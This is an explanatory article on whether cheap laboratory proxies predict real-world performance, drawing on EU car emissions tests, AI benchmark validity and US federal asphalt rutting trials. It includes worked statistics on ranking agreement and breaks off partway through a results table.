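# Whether laboratory benchmarks predict full-scale performance for new systems

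## What would it mean for a laboratory test to predict full-scale performance?

A laboratory proxy is a cheap, quick test whose result people use in place of the target performance, an outcome that matters more but takes longer or costs more to observe. Regulators measure a car's carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory because they cannot observe every new model in everyday driving before it goes on sale. Similarly, developers of AI systems test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, because, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, nobody can evaluate a system on every input or under every condition of use.

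People have grounds to trust a proxy once someone has validated it by measuring the target performance of several systems, running the same systems through the proxy, and comparing the results. Sometimes the target performance itself takes too long to measure and has to be sped up. For example, engineers who test small samples of asphalt can check their results in a full-scale accelerated trial, in which a loaded wheel runs over a real pavement and produces years of wear in weeks or months.

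The known systems are the ones in that comparison. A new system differs from them in kind, for example in its material, mechanism or training method. Re-validation means repeating the comparison with the new kind of system included.

In the European Union, for example, a laboratory procedure called the WLTP (Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure) determines a new car's official emissions. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry meters that record the fuel they burn on the road. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) compares the laboratory and on-road figures for 617,194 cars first registered in 2021.

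| Type of car | Laboratory value (g CO2/km) | Road value (g CO2/km) | Road value above laboratory value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 145.3 | 179.8 | 23.7% |
| Diesel | 153.2 | 181.0 | 18.1% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 39.6 | 139.4 | 252% |

The sample covers about 7% of that year's registrations. It over-represents heavier cars and a few manufacturers, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole fleet. That bias is unlikely to explain the last row.

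Everybody agrees that the target for cars is grams per kilometre on the road, but people often quote an AI model's benchmark score without stating the target. GPQA, for example, is a benchmark of 448 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it presented a GPQA score of 87% as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning". In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel listed three conclusions somebody might want to draw from that score: that the model reasons at graduate level, that it can write the listener's research paper, or that it can help with high-school homework. Each conclusion has its own target performance and would need its own validation.

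### Ranking, level and direction

"The test predicts real performance" can mean any of three things. It can be a claim about ranking, that the system with the better score also performs better in use. It can be a claim about level, that a system's score, perhaps after a known correction, is an accurate measure of its absolute performance in use. Or it can be a claim about direction, that a change that improves a system's score also improves its performance in use. A buyer choosing between two cars needs only the ranking, a government adding up national emissions needs the level, and an engineer who tunes an engine by its laboratory score relies on direction. The European Environment Agency says the WLTP is meant to represent real driving and to produce comparable results between vehicles, which amounts to claiming both level and ranking.

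Laboratory tests ranked plug-in hybrids correctly but underestimated their emissions. Plug-in hybrids emitted 73% less than petrol and diesel cars as a group in the laboratory, and 23% less on the road. A buyer who wanted lower emissions was therefore right, on average, to choose a plug-in hybrid, but a planner who relied on the laboratory figure of 40 grams per kilometre would have underestimated emissions on the road, which were 139 grams per kilometre.

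A test can also predict level well but rank systems wrongly when they perform similarly. The road averages for petrol and diesel cars differ by less than 1%, so a laboratory test that came within 2% of the road value for every type of car could still put the two in the wrong order. It could also fail to detect the effect of an engineer's change, or get its direction wrong, if that effect was smaller than the test's error.

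A laboratory test can predict the direction of a change even when it gets the level and ranking wrong. Among petrol cars, the average gap between laboratory and road emissions ranges from 10% to 32% depending on the manufacturer. Suppose a car from the maker with the smallest gap has a laboratory value of 140, and a car from the maker with the largest gap has a value of 130. At those average gaps, they emit about 154 and 172 on the road, so the test understates both levels and reverses the ranking. If each maker then cuts its laboratory value by 5% and its gap stays the same, both cars also emit 5% less on the road. Engineers at either company would be right to use the test to guide improvements.

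There is also some evidence that a laboratory test can rank systems correctly but get the direction of a change wrong. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* (2026), a campaign group's reading of European Environment Agency data, compares plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 with those registered in 2024. Average laboratory emissions fell from 28 to 24 grams per kilometre, while average road emissions rose from 138 to 145, still 14% below the figure for combustion cars. These averages cover two different sets of cars, so a change in who bought which models could account for part of the rise. A clean test of direction would follow one model before and after an alteration.

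A larger study found that the laboratory test predicted the direction of the change in emissions but greatly overstated its size. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, used meter data from about 8 million cars. Excluding zero-emission vehicles, they found that the average official value fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while their estimate of road emissions fell by 1%. Under the laboratory procedure that preceded the WLTP, the gap between official and road values grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to around 37% for those registered in 2016. Anyone who had measured the gap in 2001 and kept using that figure would have made steadily larger errors, even though the test's name stayed the same.

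### Predictive validity and construct validity

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies terms from psychological testing to these problems in AI. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome, and construct validity if it measures the quality it is named for. The distinction follows from what a claim is about. Some claims concern a criterion, which can be observed directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook. Others concern a construct, an abstract quality such as "mathematical reasoning" that can only be measured indirectly, through indicators.

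Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could claim that it will also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. To support the first claim, it is enough to show that systems with high olympiad scores also tend to have high textbook scores. The second claim needs more evidence. Olympiad scores should agree with other measures of mathematical reasoning (convergent validity) and agree less closely with measures of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity).

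Neither kind of validity guarantees the other. Olympiad scores that reliably predicted textbook scores would be useful for that purpose even if nobody knew what ability they measured. A sound test of chemical knowledge may predict very little about who will run a productive laboratory, because that depends on many other things. Salaudeen and colleagues examined the paper that introduced GPQA and found support for some narrow claims about answering science questions. They found no evidence of predictive validity, since the paper included no comparison of scores with later performance on specialised assessments. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

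AI benchmarks often lack both kinds of validity. A review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, cited in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. A benchmark's name can also be a poor guide to what it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. On BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, the models' ranking by accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning benchmarks than to their ranking on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

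In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether scores on four well-known common-sense benchmarks predict how 23 models perform on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge. After controlling for the models' size and general ability, they found that the scores consistently improved predictions for only a few of the eight tasks, most clearly one about characters with false beliefs and one about physical cause and effect. Versions of the benchmarks with ambiguous or faulty questions removed or reworded predicted performance no better than the originals. However, the eight tasks are themselves multiple-choice tests, and the smallest has 31 items, so the study compares one set of proxies with another and gives little evidence about performance in real use.

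The two kinds of evidence can support opposite conclusions from the same data. Zhu examined a public leaderboard on which some benchmarks represent paid professional work. A structural analysis, which looks for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together, found no separate "economic" ability. But three underlying factors predicted a model's score on a held-out economic benchmark better than a single index of general ability did. This advantage was modest, and it appeared with linear forecasting methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees. It also extended to the non-economic benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that there is anything special about the economic ones. Anyone who calls a benchmark "valid" should therefore say which kind of test it passed.

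A test's record of good forecasts describes only the systems in that record. Construct validity can add a reason to expect good forecasts for a new system. If the test measures the property that produces the target performance, and the new system's performance also depends on that property, the link between score and performance should carry over, though this argument still has to be checked. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the inference that standard machine learning theory handles best, from a model's score on a sample of data to its performance on unseen data from the same population. That inference concerns one model and more questions of the same sort, so it does not establish whether benchmark scores still go with success in use for a different kind of model.

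### How much can a handful of systems show?

Validation is expensive because it requires measuring the full-scale performance of every system in the comparison. The number of systems is therefore often small, and simple arithmetic shows that a small sample can't establish much.

Kendall's tau is a measure of agreement between two rankings. Take every possible pair of systems and ask whether the proxy and the target put the two in the same order. With *C* pairs in agreement, *D* pairs in disagreement and *n* systems in all, and no ties,

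$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For a useless proxy it averages 0.

Suppose the proxy ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E and the full-scale trial ranks them A, C, B, D, E. The two rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs and disagree on B and C, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A tau this high can also arise by chance. Five systems have 120 possible orders, and a proxy unrelated to full-scale performance would produce each of them equally often. One order matches the full-scale ranking exactly and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so an unrelated proxy would score at least 0.8 in 5 cases out of 120, or about 4% of the time.

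With four systems, the same single swap gives a tau of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and a random ranking would do at least as well 4 times in 24, or 17% of the time. Even a perfect ranking of four systems would occur by chance once in 24 tries, as often as a tau of 0.8 or better with five. A high tau quickly becomes less likely to occur by chance as the number of systems grows. With ten systems and four of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, tau is 0.82, close to the 0.8 for five systems, but a random ranking would do that well only about once in 5,600 tries.

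These odds assume that somebody picked the proxy before seeing the results. If an engineer tries ten unrelated and useless tests on the same five systems and keeps the best, the chance that it reaches 0.8 is about one in three. The odds also assume that the systems are independent. The 23 models in Gevers and Daelemans come from six families, and models from one family tend to score alike, so the effective sample size is smaller than 23. Desai and colleagues allow for this by treating whole families as the units when they estimate their uncertainty.

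Tau also ignores how much the systems differ in performance. Swapping two near-equals, like petrol and diesel cars on the road, lowers it as much as swapping two adjacent systems that perform very differently. Tau can therefore be low when the ranking errors are harmless, or high despite a serious one. Most importantly, a proxy validated on only four or five systems is weakly validated even for those systems. It may be an excellent test, but with so few systems, a good result could also be luck.

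Testing the proxy on more known systems would fix that weakness, but the proxy could still be badly wrong about a new kind of system. Suppose it ranks ten known systems perfectly, then ranks an eleventh, of a new kind, first when it actually comes last at full scale. That is the largest possible error in ranking the new system, yet 45 of the 55 pairs still agree and tau is still 0.64. Predicted values can go wrong in the same way. Road emissions from petrol and diesel cars run about 21% above the laboratory value. Applying that correction to the plug-in hybrid would have raised its laboratory figure from 39.6 grams to 48, but the meters recorded 139. The Commission traced most of that error to an assumption about how often owners would charge their cars, which no amount of data on petrol cars could have tested.

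## How was a laboratory asphalt test checked against full-scale trials?

In the 1990s, road engineers in the United States checked a new laboratory test for asphalt against full-scale pavements. The test was meant to predict rutting, the permanent tracks that wheels press into a pavement in hot weather. A pavement is mostly stone, held together by a binder, a sticky petroleum product that softens as it warms. When a truck crosses warm asphalt, the surface sinks slightly and then recovers almost fully. Ruts build up from the small part of each dip that remains.

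Highway agencies have to choose a binder before paving starts, when they can't yet see whether the road will rut. They buy binder by grade, so they need a test that works on a small sample. *Performance Testing for Superpave and Structural Validation* (2012), a Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) report, says that the United States produces hundreds of millions of tons of asphalt mix each year and that the binder alone costs billions of dollars.

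In 1987 Congress set up the Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP), which spent about $50 million of its $150 million budget on asphalt. One product was Superpave (Superior Performing Asphalt Pavements), a system of specifications that state agencies adopted for buying binder. A Superpave grade has separate parts for rutting in hot weather, cracking under repeated loads at moderate temperatures, and cracking in the cold. According to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the right grade should ensure acceptable performance only if the mix of binder and stone and the pavement's structure are both sound, and the builders make no serious mistakes.

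### What the binder test measures

The test uses a dynamic shear rheometer, a machine that holds a thin disc of binder between two plates and twists it back and forth. If the stress on the disc rises and falls as a sine wave, the strain (how far the disc deforms) follows the same pattern after a delay:

$$\tau(t)=\tau_{\max}\sin\omega t,\qquad \gamma(t)=\gamma_{\max}\sin(\omega t-\delta)$$

Here *τ* is the stress, *γ* is the strain and *ω* is the frequency in radians per second. The binder's complex shear modulus, |*G*\*| = *τ*max/*γ*max, is its total resistance to deformation. The phase angle, *δ*, is the delay between stress and strain. It is 0° for a perfectly elastic material, which returns all the energy put into it, and 90° for a purely viscous liquid, which returns none.

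The rutting parameter combines the two. Stuart, Mogawer and Romero (2000) set out the reasoning in *Validation of Asphalt Binder and Mixture Tests That Measure Rutting Susceptibility*, FHWA's report on its full-scale check of the test. They begin with the energy that a given volume of binder loses in one cycle of loading, which is the stress multiplied by the change in strain, added up over the cycle:

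$$\Delta U=\oint\tau\,d\gamma=\tau_{\max}\gamma_{\max}\,\omega\int_0^{2\pi/\omega}\sin\omega t\,\cos(\omega t-\delta)\,dt=\pi\,\tau_{\max}\gamma_{\max}\sin\delta$$

The elastic part of the response stores energy and returns it within the cycle, so only the viscous part, which is proportional to sin *δ*, contributes to the net energy lost.

Superpave assumes that traffic subjects every binder to the same maximum stress, while the strain depends on how stiff the binder is. Replacing *γ*max with *τ*max/|*G*\*| gives

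$$\Delta U=\frac{\pi\,\tau_{\max}^2\,\sin\delta}{|G^*|}$$

Since *π* and *τ*max are the same for every binder, the energy lost is proportional to sin *δ*/|*G*\*|. A binder that loses less energy should rut less. Paving engineers were used to thinking in terms of a modulus, so the developers inverted the fraction to get |*G*\*|/sin *δ*, where a higher value should mean less rutting.

Stiffness has much more influence on this score than elasticity. The most elastic binder in FHWA's study had a phase angle of about 56° at 60 °C. The sine of 56° is 0.83, so this binder scored only about a fifth higher than an equally stiff binder with no elasticity would.

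To measure a binder's high-temperature grade, a technician ages a sample in an oven and then finds the temperature at which |*G*\*|/sin *δ* equals 2.20 kilopascals. A binder that reaches this value at 70 °C has a grade of 70. The grades used for purchasing go up in steps of 6 °C.

The derivation is valid only if the binder is linear viscoelastic, meaning that its modulus and phase angle do not depend on the size of the stress. If so, a laboratory can compare how binders would behave under a truck by twisting samples gently. The derivation also treats all the lost energy as permanent flow. Some binders recover part of their deformation slowly after the load is removed, and a rheometer test without pauses between cycles cannot separate that part from permanent deformation. Stuart and colleagues expected this error to be negligible for ordinary binders at grading temperatures, although polymers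 can make it larger. A purchaser who relies on the score also assumes that binders rank in the same order once they are mixed with stone.

### The evidence at the time of adoption

The first evidence for the parameter was limited. The graph that SHRP used to justify its rutting criterion, which FHWA reproduces, has only six data points, taken from a personal communication. They came from wheel-tracking tests, in which a small wheel rolls repeatedly over a slab of asphalt in a laboratory. Six points can suggest a trend but are too few to show whether it holds for several kinds of binder.

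SHRP planned to add much stronger evidence in three stages. Researchers would first compare binder properties with results from laboratory tests on asphalt mixtures and, to a lesser degree, from full-scale accelerated trials. They would then complete the comparison with performance data from the field. The third stage, the most realistic check, would use test sections in the Long-Term Pavement Performance program, which monitors roads in service. Under the plan, agencies would start using the specifications, and purchasers would depend on the parameter, before this stage was complete. This was hard to avoid because a road in service takes years to show how well it lasts.

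### What an accelerated trial leaves out

FHWA runs full-scale trials with the Accelerated Loading Facility, a 29-metre frame with a moving wheel that represents half of a truck's single rear axle. In the rutting study, the wheel carried a load of 43 kilonewtons (about 4.4 tonnes), while heat lamps kept the pavement close to a chosen temperature. The machine can make about 50,000 passes a week. The weakest pavement failed after 670 passes, or about two hours of continuous running, and the strongest withstood 200,000, which takes about a month.

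Stuart and colleagues counted a pavement as failed when the rut in its asphalt layer reached 20 millimetres, a tenth of the layer's thickness. Because the crushed stone underneath also sinks, they fixed metal plates to the top of the stone, measured how far the plates moved, and subtracted that from the total rut depth.

The trial applies many loads in a short time but leaves out much of what happens to a real road. Ordinary traffic mixes light and heavy vehicles, which travel at different speeds and wander across the lane. FHWA used one wide tyre that followed the same track at about 18 kilometres per hour, partly because this is the easiest kind of loading to model. The pavement also stayed hot throughout, whereas a real road is exposed to cooler nights, winters and rain.

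Such a trial is hard to make equivalent to highway traffic, as the choice of temperature shows. The researchers first planned to heat the pavements to 70 °C. But a slow wheel presses on each spot for longer than a truck at highway speed, which gives the binder more time to flow. In rheometer measurements, slowing the load from 80 to 18 kilometres per hour had about the same effect on |*G*\*|/sin *δ* as heating the binder by 10 °C, so they lowered the target to 58 °C. The trial's equivalence to highway traffic therefore depends partly on the laboratory parameter it was meant to check.

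Ageing also had a large effect. One pavement took 8,984 passes to develop a 20-millimetre rut in 1994. Another site in the same lane took 61,400 in 1998, almost seven times as many. Stuart and colleagues attributed the increase to hardening of the binder, which had gained roughly one grade in that time. Another lane showed no such trend, so no single correction for age would have worked for every pavement. A full-scale accelerated trial is still a proxy for performance on the road, although a much closer one than a test on a disc of binder.

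### Five binders at full scale

FHWA started the validation study in 1992 (Sherwood, Thomas and Qi, 1998, *Correlation of Superpave G\*/Sin Delta with Rutting Test Results*). The agency had 12 pavement lanes built in McLean, Virginia, in 1993, each with room for four tests, and began running the test wheel over them in late spring 1994. The work on rutting continued until 1999.

The main comparison used three ordinary asphalt binders, AC-5, AC-10 and AC-20, and two modified binders, Novophalt and Styrelf. Novophalt was AC-10 blended with 6.5% polyethylene by mass, and Styrelf was AC-20 reacted with 4% by volume of styrene-butadiene, a rubbery polymer. All five pavements had the same stone design, with a nominal maximum stone size of 19 millimetres, and the same target binder content, so that differences in rutting would come mainly from the binder. The table gives the results at 58 °C, with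 the laboratory parameter adjusted for the speed of the wheel.

| Binder | High-temperature grade | \|*G*\*\|/sin *δ* (kPa) | Wheel passes to a 20 mm rut in the asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | 59 | 0.66 | 670 |
| AC-10 | 65 | 1.38 | 1,900 |
| AC-20 | 70 | 2.70 | 2,730 |
| Novophalt | 77 | 6.83 | 6,000,000 (extrapolated) |
| Styrelf | 88 | 13.71 | 220,000 (extrapolated) |

The parameter ranked the three ordinary binders correctly, although the difference between AC-10 and AC-20 was within the trial's margin of error. It also correctly ranked both modified binders above the ordinary ones. But it rated Styrelf about twice as highly as Novophalt, even though the Novophalt pavement rutted less. After about 200,000 passes, the rut was 18 millimetres deep in the Styrelf pavement and 9 millimetres deep in the Novophalt pavement.

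Only that pair is in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is a respectable 0.8, but it is also the only pair that compares two modified binders. An agency would have chosen well if it used the parameter to decide whether to pay for a modified binder, but would have picked the one that rutted more if it had to choose between these two. Even then, its pavement would have been far better than any of the ordinary ones.

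The parameter was much worse at predicting how long the modified binders would last. From AC-5 to AC-20, the parameter and the number of passes to failure both rise about fourfold. If passes had continued to rise in proportion, Novophalt would have failed after about 6,900 passes and Styrelf after about 13,900, but neither had failed by 200,000. Superpave never specified that a pavement's life would be proportional to the parameter, but extrapolating that way from the ordinary binders would have underestimated the life of both modified ones by a factor of more than ten.

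Stuart and colleagues called the overall correlation very poor, reporting an r² of 0.34 between the parameter and the logarithm of the number of passes, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The figures in the table above give an r² of about 0.5. Both values depend heavily on the 6 million passes for Novophalt, which the researchers estimated by extending a curve far beyond the 208,805 passes the machine made.

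The size of the reversal also depends on how rut depth is measured. Counting the sinking of the crushed stone underneath, the Novophalt pavement reached 20 millimetres after 39,600 passes and the Styrelf pavement after 23,200. Novophalt still did better, but by a factor of 1.7 rather than the 27 found when only the asphalt is measured. The asphalt-only measure is a fairer test of the binder, though the total depth is closer to what a driver would notice. Novophalt also resisted rutting better at 70 °C and 76 °C, according to a memorandum attached to the report, by Stuart, Needham and colleagues (1999).

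Evidence on the pass mark of 2.20 kilopascals was mixed. The abstract of the FHWA report describes it as apparently valid. But in a later chapter comparing the parameter with several rutting tests, Stuart and colleagues report that laboratory wheel-tracking results supported the pass mark, while full-scale results suggested it was too low. They had too few pavements to propose a better one.

### Why did the two modified binders change places?

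Some of the disagreement could have come from the trial itself. The Novophalt pavement ran cooler than the Styrelf pavement, which would have helped it resist rutting. Stuart and colleagues recalculated the parameter at the recorded temperatures. Styrelf still scored higher in the top 20 millimetres, the two were statistically equal at a depth of about 100 millimetres, and Novophalt scored higher near the bottom of the layer. They concluded that temperature had confounded the experiment but that it did not clearly explain the reversal. Air voids, the pockets of air left in the asphalt after compaction, also differed between lanes by as much as six percentage points, even though the specification was meant to keep them similar.

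Chance is a less likely explanation, though the study could not rule it out directly because the researchers repeated the test at 58 °C on only three pavements, none with a modified binder. One pair of results was almost identical, at 2,724 and 2,741 passes, while another was 8,984 and 15,000. When the researchers applied the typical variation in these pairs to all the pavements, the gap between Novophalt and Styrelf was well outside the margin of error. That calculation assumes that pavements with modified binders vary no more than ordinary ones.

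Stuart and colleagues checked whether the parameter combined the binder's properties in the wrong way. They tried the modulus and the phase angle separately, the viscosity under very slow shearing, several loading frequencies, and binder they had extracted from the worn pavements. Styrelf ranked above Novophalt in every case.

The researchers also tested whether slow recovery explained the disagreement between the laboratory results and the pavements. They loaded each binder four times, with a rest after each load. At 64 °C, lengthening the rest from one second to nine cut Novophalt's permanent strain from 0.84 to 0.70 and Styrelf's from 0.32 to 0.15. Allowing for slow recovery therefore made Styrelf look even better in the laboratory and widened the disagreement.

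These failures suggest that testing the binder alone left out something important. In a pavement, stones lock together and limit how far the binder can flow. Stuart and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the strain from a single wheel pass was permanent in the AC-5 pavement, and 0.6% in the Novophalt pavement. When they loaded the same binders alone in the rheometer, with rest periods, the figures were 97% and 84%. With a gap this large, a binder's interaction with the stone could easily change the ranking.

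A further experiment gave this idea some support. Stuart, Needham and colleagues mixed the binders with fine stone dust to make mastic, the paste that fills the gaps between larger stones, and measured |*G*\*|/sin *δ* again. When the dust included hydrated lime, as it did in the real pavements, Novophalt measured 141 kilopascals and Styrelf 83, the same order as in the full-scale trials. With stone dust alone, Styrelf ranked higher in one round of tests and Novophalt in the next. The Novophalt results were not reproducible, and nobody knew why a little lime had raised them so much, so the memorandum called its findings preliminary. The study ended without resolving the discrepancy, and FHWA later ran another full-scale trial to look for a better binder test.

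### Tests on the whole mixture

If the problem was how binder and stone interact, tests on the finished mixture should do better, and at first they did. Stuart and colleagues found that ten laboratory measurements ranked the five mixtures in the same order as the full-scale trial, including Novophalt ahead of Styrelf. Three of the measurements came from wheel-tracking machines developed in France, Hamburg and Georgia, one from a test that repeatedly squeezes a cylinder of asphalt, and six from a machine that shears it.

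Ten exact matches are unlikely to be luck, even though the measurements are not independent. Two details weaken the result a little. First, the shear tests that matched were run at 40 °C. At 58 °C, the temperature of the full-scale trial, Stuart and colleagues found the shear results highly variable and unrelated to pavement performance, and left them out of their later comparison. Second, the squeezing test gave the right order at 58 °C but put Styrelf slightly ahead at 40 °C.

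The researchers then varied the stone. They had built two more pavements with the AC-5 and AC-20 binders and a coarser mixture of stones, whose nominal maximum size was 37.5 millimetres. At full scale the effect was enormous:

| Binder | Passes to a 20 mm rut, 19 mm stone | Passes to a 20 mm rut, 37.5 mm stone |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | 670 | 11,990 |
| AC-20 | 2,730 | 57,520 |

Larger stone increased the number of passes about twentyfold, while the better binder increased it four- or fivefold. The softer binder with large stone outlasted the stiffer binder with small stone, and a test on binder alone can't detect any of these differences.

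None of the laboratory mixture tests reproduced the full-scale results for these four pavements either. The ten measurements that had ranked the five binders perfectly responded to the binder's grade but not to the size of the stone. Another wheel-tracking machine, built at Purdue University, did respond to the stone but could not distinguish AC-5 from AC-20. The first comparison had therefore validated the mixture tests only for changes of binder. An engineer who relied on those ten measurements to predict rutting would have missed the effect of stone size, which is one of the most effective ways to prevent it.

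Stone size may not account for the whole improvement, because the coarser mixtures also contained 0.85 percentage points less binder and used stone from a different quarry. Stuart and colleagues also found that the binder in these mixtures had hardened more by the time they tested it, probably because there was less of it. The laboratory tests should still have predicted the improvement, whatever caused it.

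### The early failures at WesTrack

A second full-scale experiment, at the WesTrack test track in Nevada, tested Superpave's method for designing the whole mixture. Automated trucks drove over 26 sections of pavement, and by September 1996, after about a million standard axle loads, several had rutted. As engineers had expected, the sections with the most binder did worst. But the Asphalt Institute's *WesTrack Analysis* (1997) reports that fine-graded mixtures were unexpectedly outperforming coarse-graded ones. This does not contradict the result in Virginia, since "coarse-graded" describes the balance of stone sizes, and a coarse-graded mixture does not have to contain larger stones.

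These first failures were weak evidence against Superpave. In December 1996 FHWA noted that only four of the 26 sections followed a true Superpave design. The others deliberately departed from it to imitate the variation in ordinary construction. But even those four showed signs of early rutting, and FHWA suspected that the stones were not angular enough to lock together.

Builders replaced some of the sections in June 1997, and the trucks returned in mid-July. Most of the new sections deformed significantly within five days of traffic, according to FHWA's *Performance of Coarse-Graded Mixes at WesTrack*. These failures were harder to dismiss than the earlier ones. FHWA worried that Superpave's procedures were missing a critical step, so it appointed a team of academics, industry representatives and state engineers to find the cause.

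In October 1997, FHWA's *Team Evaluates Rutting Problems at WesTrack* reported the team's consensus that a combination of factors in the materials, including a coarse-graded mixture, had caused the rutting. Several members disagreed about how much of the rutting the materials explained. In a minority report, which FHWA published as an appendix, they argued that the pavement's structural design may have contributed significantly.

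The dispute mattered because Superpave assumes a sound pavement structure. If the structure was at fault, the ruts were poor evidence against the mixture design method. If the materials were at fault, the method had approved mixtures that failed within days. The full-scale failure alone could not establish which was the cause. WesTrack still led to changes in some of the original Superpave specifications and the mixture design method, according to the National Cooperative Highway Research Program, which published the project's results.

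## What did it take to re-validate the test for modified asphalt?

It took a second full-scale trial, on 12 new pavement lanes. FHWA built the lanes in 2002 and published its final report ten years later. The trial favoured a new binder test, which now has its own purchasing specification. But much of the support for the new test came from other laboratory tests, and the pavements alone gave only weak evidence that it predicts rutting better than the old one.

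### How polymers upset the old test

SHRP had validated |*G*\*|/sin *δ*, the rheometer score that buyers use to predict rutting, largely on unmodified binders. According to FHWA, polymer-modified binders became common after agencies had adopted the score. Modified binders differ from unmodified ones in two ways that matter for the test.

First, modified binders recover slowly. A polymer such as styrene-butadiene-styrene (SBS) forms a loose network of long, springy molecules within the asphalt. A passing wheel stretches the network, which then pulls the binder back. This can take several seconds because the network has to drag a thick liquid with it. Each cycle of the standard test lasts only about 0.6 seconds, so the test counts deformation that would recover later as permanent.

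Second, a modified binder's response depends on the size of the load. FHWA argues that the standard test deforms the binder too little to activate the polymer network. A heavy load may also pull parts of the network loose. In either case, a technician can't measure the binder's stiffness with a gentle twist and assume it will be the same under a truck.

SHRP's researchers had begun with a test better suited to modified binders. They pressed a piston repeatedly into samples of binder, some of which contained polymers, with a rest after each load, and measured the deformation that remained. They dropped this apparatus when they adopted the rheometer, which was more practical.

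In a study that NCHRP launched in 1996, researchers made mixtures to identical designs, using different binders with the same high-temperature grade. They found that |*G*\*|/sin *δ* did not control how much the mixtures deformed, and they recommended a test that repeatedly loads the binder and lets it rest.

### Measuring the strain that remains

The multiple stress creep and recovery (MSCR) test applies this idea with the same rheometer that laboratories already own. The machine twists the binder with a constant stress for one second, releases it for nine seconds, and repeats the cycle. It does this at a low stress of 0.1 kilopascals and then at 3.2 kilopascals. The main result is the non-recovered compliance, *J*nr, which is the strain left at the end of the rest, *γ*u, divided by the stress, *τ*:

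$$J_{nr}=\frac{\gamma_u}{\tau},\qquad \text{percent recovery}=100\times\frac{\gamma_p-\gamma_u}{\gamma_p}$$

Here *γ*p is the peak strain, just before the machine releases the binder. A lower *J*nr should mean less rutting.

FHWA tested one polymer-modified binder at 64 °C and measured a *J*nr of 0.362 per kilopascal at the higher stress of 3.2 kPa, with 63% recovery. The strain remaining after each cycle was about 0.362 × 3.2 = 1.16. This was 37% of the peak strain, so the peak was about 1.16/0.37 = 3.1. At the lower stress of 0.1 kPa, *J*nr was 0.291 and the remaining strain was about 0.029. Raising the stress 32-fold increased the permanent strain about 40-fold. In a linear material, the strain would also have risen 32-fold and *J*nr would have stayed the same, so the test also measures how far the binder departs from the linearity assumption behind the old parameter.

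Retesting the same binder accidentally showed what the old test can miss. In 2008, FHWA used a solvent to extract the binder from pavement cores and tested it again. The high-temperature grade of the binder from one lane had barely changed, from 74.5 °C originally to 74.8 °C, but its recovery had fallen from 63% to 12% and its *J*nr had doubled to 0.736. The researchers suspected that the solvent had failed to remove all the polymer from the stone. If they were right, the binder had lost much of its polymer with almost no effect on its grade. However, the binder had also aged in the pavement for about six years, and hardening could have offset the lost stiffness.

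In the first full-scale trial, giving the binders time to recover had only widened the disagreement over Novophalt and Styrelf, the one pair that the old parameter ranked wrongly. This was a reason for caution about tests that allow for recovery, so any replacement for the old parameter needed its own full-scale evidence.

### The second full-scale trial

The highway test sections in SHRP's validation plan had provided little help. Each site was meant to include a stretch paved with a deliberately unsuitable binder. A 2001 analysis of 26 sites, which FHWA summarises, found no significant difference in rutting or cracking between the suitable and unsuitable binders. However, about 80% of the sections had rutted very little, and at 18 of the 26 sites the supposedly unsuitable binder was not one that should have caused more rutting and cracking. The analysis therefore did not support the specification,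 but it was only weak evidence against it.

FHWA returned to its test site in Virginia. According to the Transportation Pooled Fund, through which agencies share research costs, the study received commitments of $1,259,000. Seven of the new lanes had 100 mm of asphalt and five had 150 mm. Nearly all used the same stone and proportion of binder. The main rutting tests loaded the pavements much as the first trial had, but at 64 °C.

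FHWA chose binders with similar rutting grades but different fatigue grades. Fatigue cracks form when traffic bends a pavement many times at moderate temperatures, and SHRP had a separate binder score for them. The reasoning again starts with the energy lost in a loading cycle, *πτ*max*γ*max sin *δ*. If every binder undergoes the same strain, and not the same stress as in the rutting derivation, then *τ*max equals |*G*\*|*γ*max and

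$$\Delta U=\pi\,\gamma_{\max}^2\,|G^*|\sin\delta$$

A lower value of |*G*\*| sin *δ* should therefore mean less cracking. The fatigue grade is the temperature at which this value reaches the permitted maximum of 5 megapascals in an aged binder, and a lower temperature is better.

The table gives both grades and the rut depth in the asphalt after 25,000 wheel passes. The control contained no polymer, and neither did the air-blown binder, which the supplier stiffened by blowing air through it. The soft SBS binder had more polymer than the other SBS binder but a softer base asphalt. The terpolymer reacts chemically with the asphalt, and the last binder was a blend of SBS and rubber from old tyres.

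| Binder | Rutting grade (°C) | Fatigue grade (°C) | Rut, 100 mm lanes (mm) | Rut, 150 mm lanes (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.9–73.2 | 25.4–26.1 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| Air-blown | 74.1 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| SBS | 74.4 | 17.7 | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Soft SBS | 71.8 | 8.6 | – | 15–17 |
| Terpolymer | 74.5 | 14.3 | 16.0 (extrapolated) | 11.1 |
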